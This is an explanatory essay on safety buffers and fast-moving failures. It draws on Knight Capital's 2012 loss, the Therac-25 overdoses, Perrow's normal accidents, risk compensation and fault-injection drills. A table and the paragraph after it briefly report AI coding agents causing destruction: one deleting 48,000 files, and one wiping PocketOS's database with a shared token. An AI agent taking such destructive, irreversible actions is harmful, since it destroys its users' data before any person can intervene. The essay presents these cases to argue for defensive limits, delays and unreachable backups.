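Knight Capital was a trading firm that handled about 10% of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost over $460 million because of a fault in one of its servers. The fullest account is the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could then no longer detect when an order was complete and stop.

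In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had formerly switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The installation could not have revealed the fault as a staged release might, because no customer's order used the flag until the exchange's program began.

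When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

Knight's attempt to fix the problem made it worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which left them with Power Peg. Orders still arrived with the flag set, so all eight servers now ran the old function. A rollback works only if the old version can handle what the system currently receives, and here it could not. Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders too. The SEC does not give the time of the rollback, so the rollback's share of the loss is unknown.

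Several controls could have limited the damage:

- From 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.
- A monitoring screen showed positions but not their limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and the fault itself caused heavy trading.
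- Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

All of these depended on an employee to notice the problem, understand it and decide to stop trading, so in effect they shared a component.

### When errors outrun people

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If staff had stopped the router after five minutes, the loss at that rate would have been about $51 million. An automatic limit could have reduced the loss much further. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have reached the account's $2 million limit in under a second. A hard stop at that level might also have interrupted normal trading, because the account held positions from other sources. But even a $200 million limit could have stopped the router within about 90 seconds.

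A person can act as a buffer only if:

margin ÷ rate of loss > time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

The margin is the most the company can afford to lose. If the retailer can afford to lose $100,000 and a wrong price list costs it $83,000 an hour, its staff have 72 minutes before the loss exceeds the margin. If Knight could have afforded to lose $100 million, its staff would have had ten minutes.

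| Case | Pace | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer with a wrong price list | $83,000 an hour | 90 minutes, if staff are as quick as Citigroup's |
| Knight Capital | $10 million a minute | 45 minutes |
| Files deleted by a coding agent | About 480 files a second | Just over 100 seconds |
| PocketOS | A whole database in one command | 9 seconds |

In the third case, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent running in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files. Quicker monitoring would not have saved PocketOS, because the damage was complete before anyone could have read an alert. At that speed, the useful buffers are those that need no human decision in the moment: automatic limits, delays before an action takes effect, and copies that the agent cannot reach. With Railway's 48-hour delay, a nine-second deletion takes two days, which gives people time to respond.

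### Therac-25

A buffer can also disappear because people trust another protection instead. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays took a beam about a hundred times stronger, which had to hit a metal target before it reached the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that kept the beam off if the equipment was in the wrong position. AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from older machines.

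That software had a timing fault. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the machine could miss part of the correction and fire the strong beam without the target in place. After two such accidents in Texas, a physicist in Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. On that machine, the interlocks had stopped the beam and the fault had only blown fuses, so nobody had realised the software had a dangerous fault.

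The Therac-20's record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, and only weak evidence about the software alone. Suppose software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 treatments and an independent interlock misses one such error in 1,000. Over 100,000 treatments, the software would make about ten dangerous errors, but the chance that anyone was hurt would be only about 1%. A manufacturer that looks only at injuries might conclude that the interlock is unnecessary, but without it the next 100,000 treatments would injure about ten people.

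The manufacturer, AECL, left software faults out of its safety analysis. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and did not explain the figure. Its eventual repairs included an independent hardware shutdown.

Before a company removes a protection because nothing has gone wrong, it needs to know how often that protection has acted. If the retailer went a year without a large wrong refund, the cap may be the reason if it stopped the agent early every week, but probably isn't if it never did.

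### Perrow and the critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however many protections they have. He wrote the book after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The systems he had in mind are complex, which by his definition means that their parts can interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another quickly, with little slack in which to intervene.

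Small failures happen constantly in any large system. In a complex one, some will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects will spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

On this view, extra safety devices can make things worse by adding new interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate installed as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also thought that no organisation could manage such systems well, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures.

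Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disputed this last point. They studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, officers normally gave orders by rank, but when the deck was busy, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The crew trained constantly and praised people who reported their own mistakes. With effort, an organisation could apparently be both centralised and flexible.

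Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched at Florida. A test tape simulating an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The false alarm caused no harm, but it suggests that a good safety record can hide close calls.

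Leveson and three colleagues criticised both theories in 2009. They argued that the Berkeley researchers confused reliability with safety. A valve that opens on every command from a computer is reliable, but it is unsafe if the command is wrong. They also thought Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated redundancy as the main engineering remedy, although designers can also make systems simpler and less tightly coupled.

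Knight's loss can support either side. An unused function, a recycled flag and a missed server combined in a way nobody had predicted, in a very fast market, as Perrow would expect. But the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Perrow could answer that such checks are easy to name afterwards, and that the next accident will need a different one. However, two other measures would have helped even if nobody had predicted the details. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have made the system simpler, and an automatic position limit would have stopped the router whatever was wrong with it.

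The claim that an accident will happen sooner or later is also nearly impossible to refute, but it matters less than how often accidents happen. One explosion in 900 years and one in 10,000 years are both inevitable in Perrow's sense, but most people would give up a lot to get the lower rate.

### Do buffers invite riskier use?

People sometimes respond to a protection by taking more risk, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, and the drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to drive less carefully.

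Added risk-taking seems rarely to cancel out a safety measure's whole benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws had reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers compensated by taking more risks. One plausible reason is that a seat belt doesn't change how the car handles, whereas drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working and use them to go faster. If so, buffers that make daily work faster or easier, such as an undo button, are more likely to encourage risk-taking than an off-site backup that nobody thinks about.

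There is little direct evidence on how people compensate when they use AI agents. Crane told ABC News that PocketOS had believed it was protected. The Railway customer who lost a database afterwards complained that the company's account of the PocketOS recovery suggested broader protection than Railway offered. Both remarks came after the damage, so they cannot show that either customer would otherwise have been more careful.

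The retailer's figures show how compensation would use up a buffer. A one-day hold on refunds cuts the expected loss from $200 a day to $100. If managers then drop the checks before payment, which had been catching half of the wrong refunds, the loss returns to $200 a day. This may be sensible on average, because the company saves the cost of the checks, but it now relies mostly on the hold. If the hold stops working, the loss rises to $400 a day, and the managers may not realise they have given up the margin that would have limited it.

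Often nobody makes this choice deliberately. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes work towards the limit of what is safe, because each small step usually does no visible harm. A company can resist this by writing down what a new buffer is for. If it is meant to allow faster work, someone should recalculate the worst case. If it is meant to reduce harm, the old checks should stay.

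### Drills and fault injection

Knight had reviewed its controls before its loss. According to the SEC (2013), Knight mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Fault injection tests this by causing a fault on purpose and observing the result.

Netflix made the practice well known in the early 2010s with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down live servers at random. It runs during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. The company later rehearsed the loss of an entire AWS region by moving its customers to other regions. When a real fault hit one of AWS's main regions in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption and credited these rehearsals for limiting it.

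In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measurement that shows whether the service is healthy, such as the number of videos started per second, and predict that it will stay steady during a particular fault. They then cause that fault for a small share of users, with a way to stop at once, and compare those users with the rest. If the prediction was wrong, they have found a weakness while exposing only a few people to it.

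Random drills are a poor way to find shared causes. If one cause defeats all three of the fuel tank's layers in 1% of cases, engineers need about 300 full drills to have a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once. But if they suspect the power supply, they can cut the power in a single test and see which layers still work. Fault injection is therefore most efficient after someone has drawn the fault tree and identified which shared parts to test.

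PocketOS could have tested its shared token in an afternoon by creating a dummy database with a backup, deleting it with the token, and trying to restore it. The test would have shown that the token could delete databases, that the command ran without delay, and that the backup disappeared too. It would also have shown how long Railway took to answer a request for help. At Knight, a practice rollback with the new flag switched on could have shown that the old code no longer worked safely.

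Drills need to test people as well as machines. A drill can reveal that only one employee knows how to stop a system, or that the emergency login depends on the system that has failed, as it did at Cloudflare. People may respond faster to a drill they expect than to a real failure at three in the morning, so some companies run a few drills without warning.

Drills can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery drill. On Monday one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a test data check to its recovery checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders to the market, and ten months later the router sent such orders.
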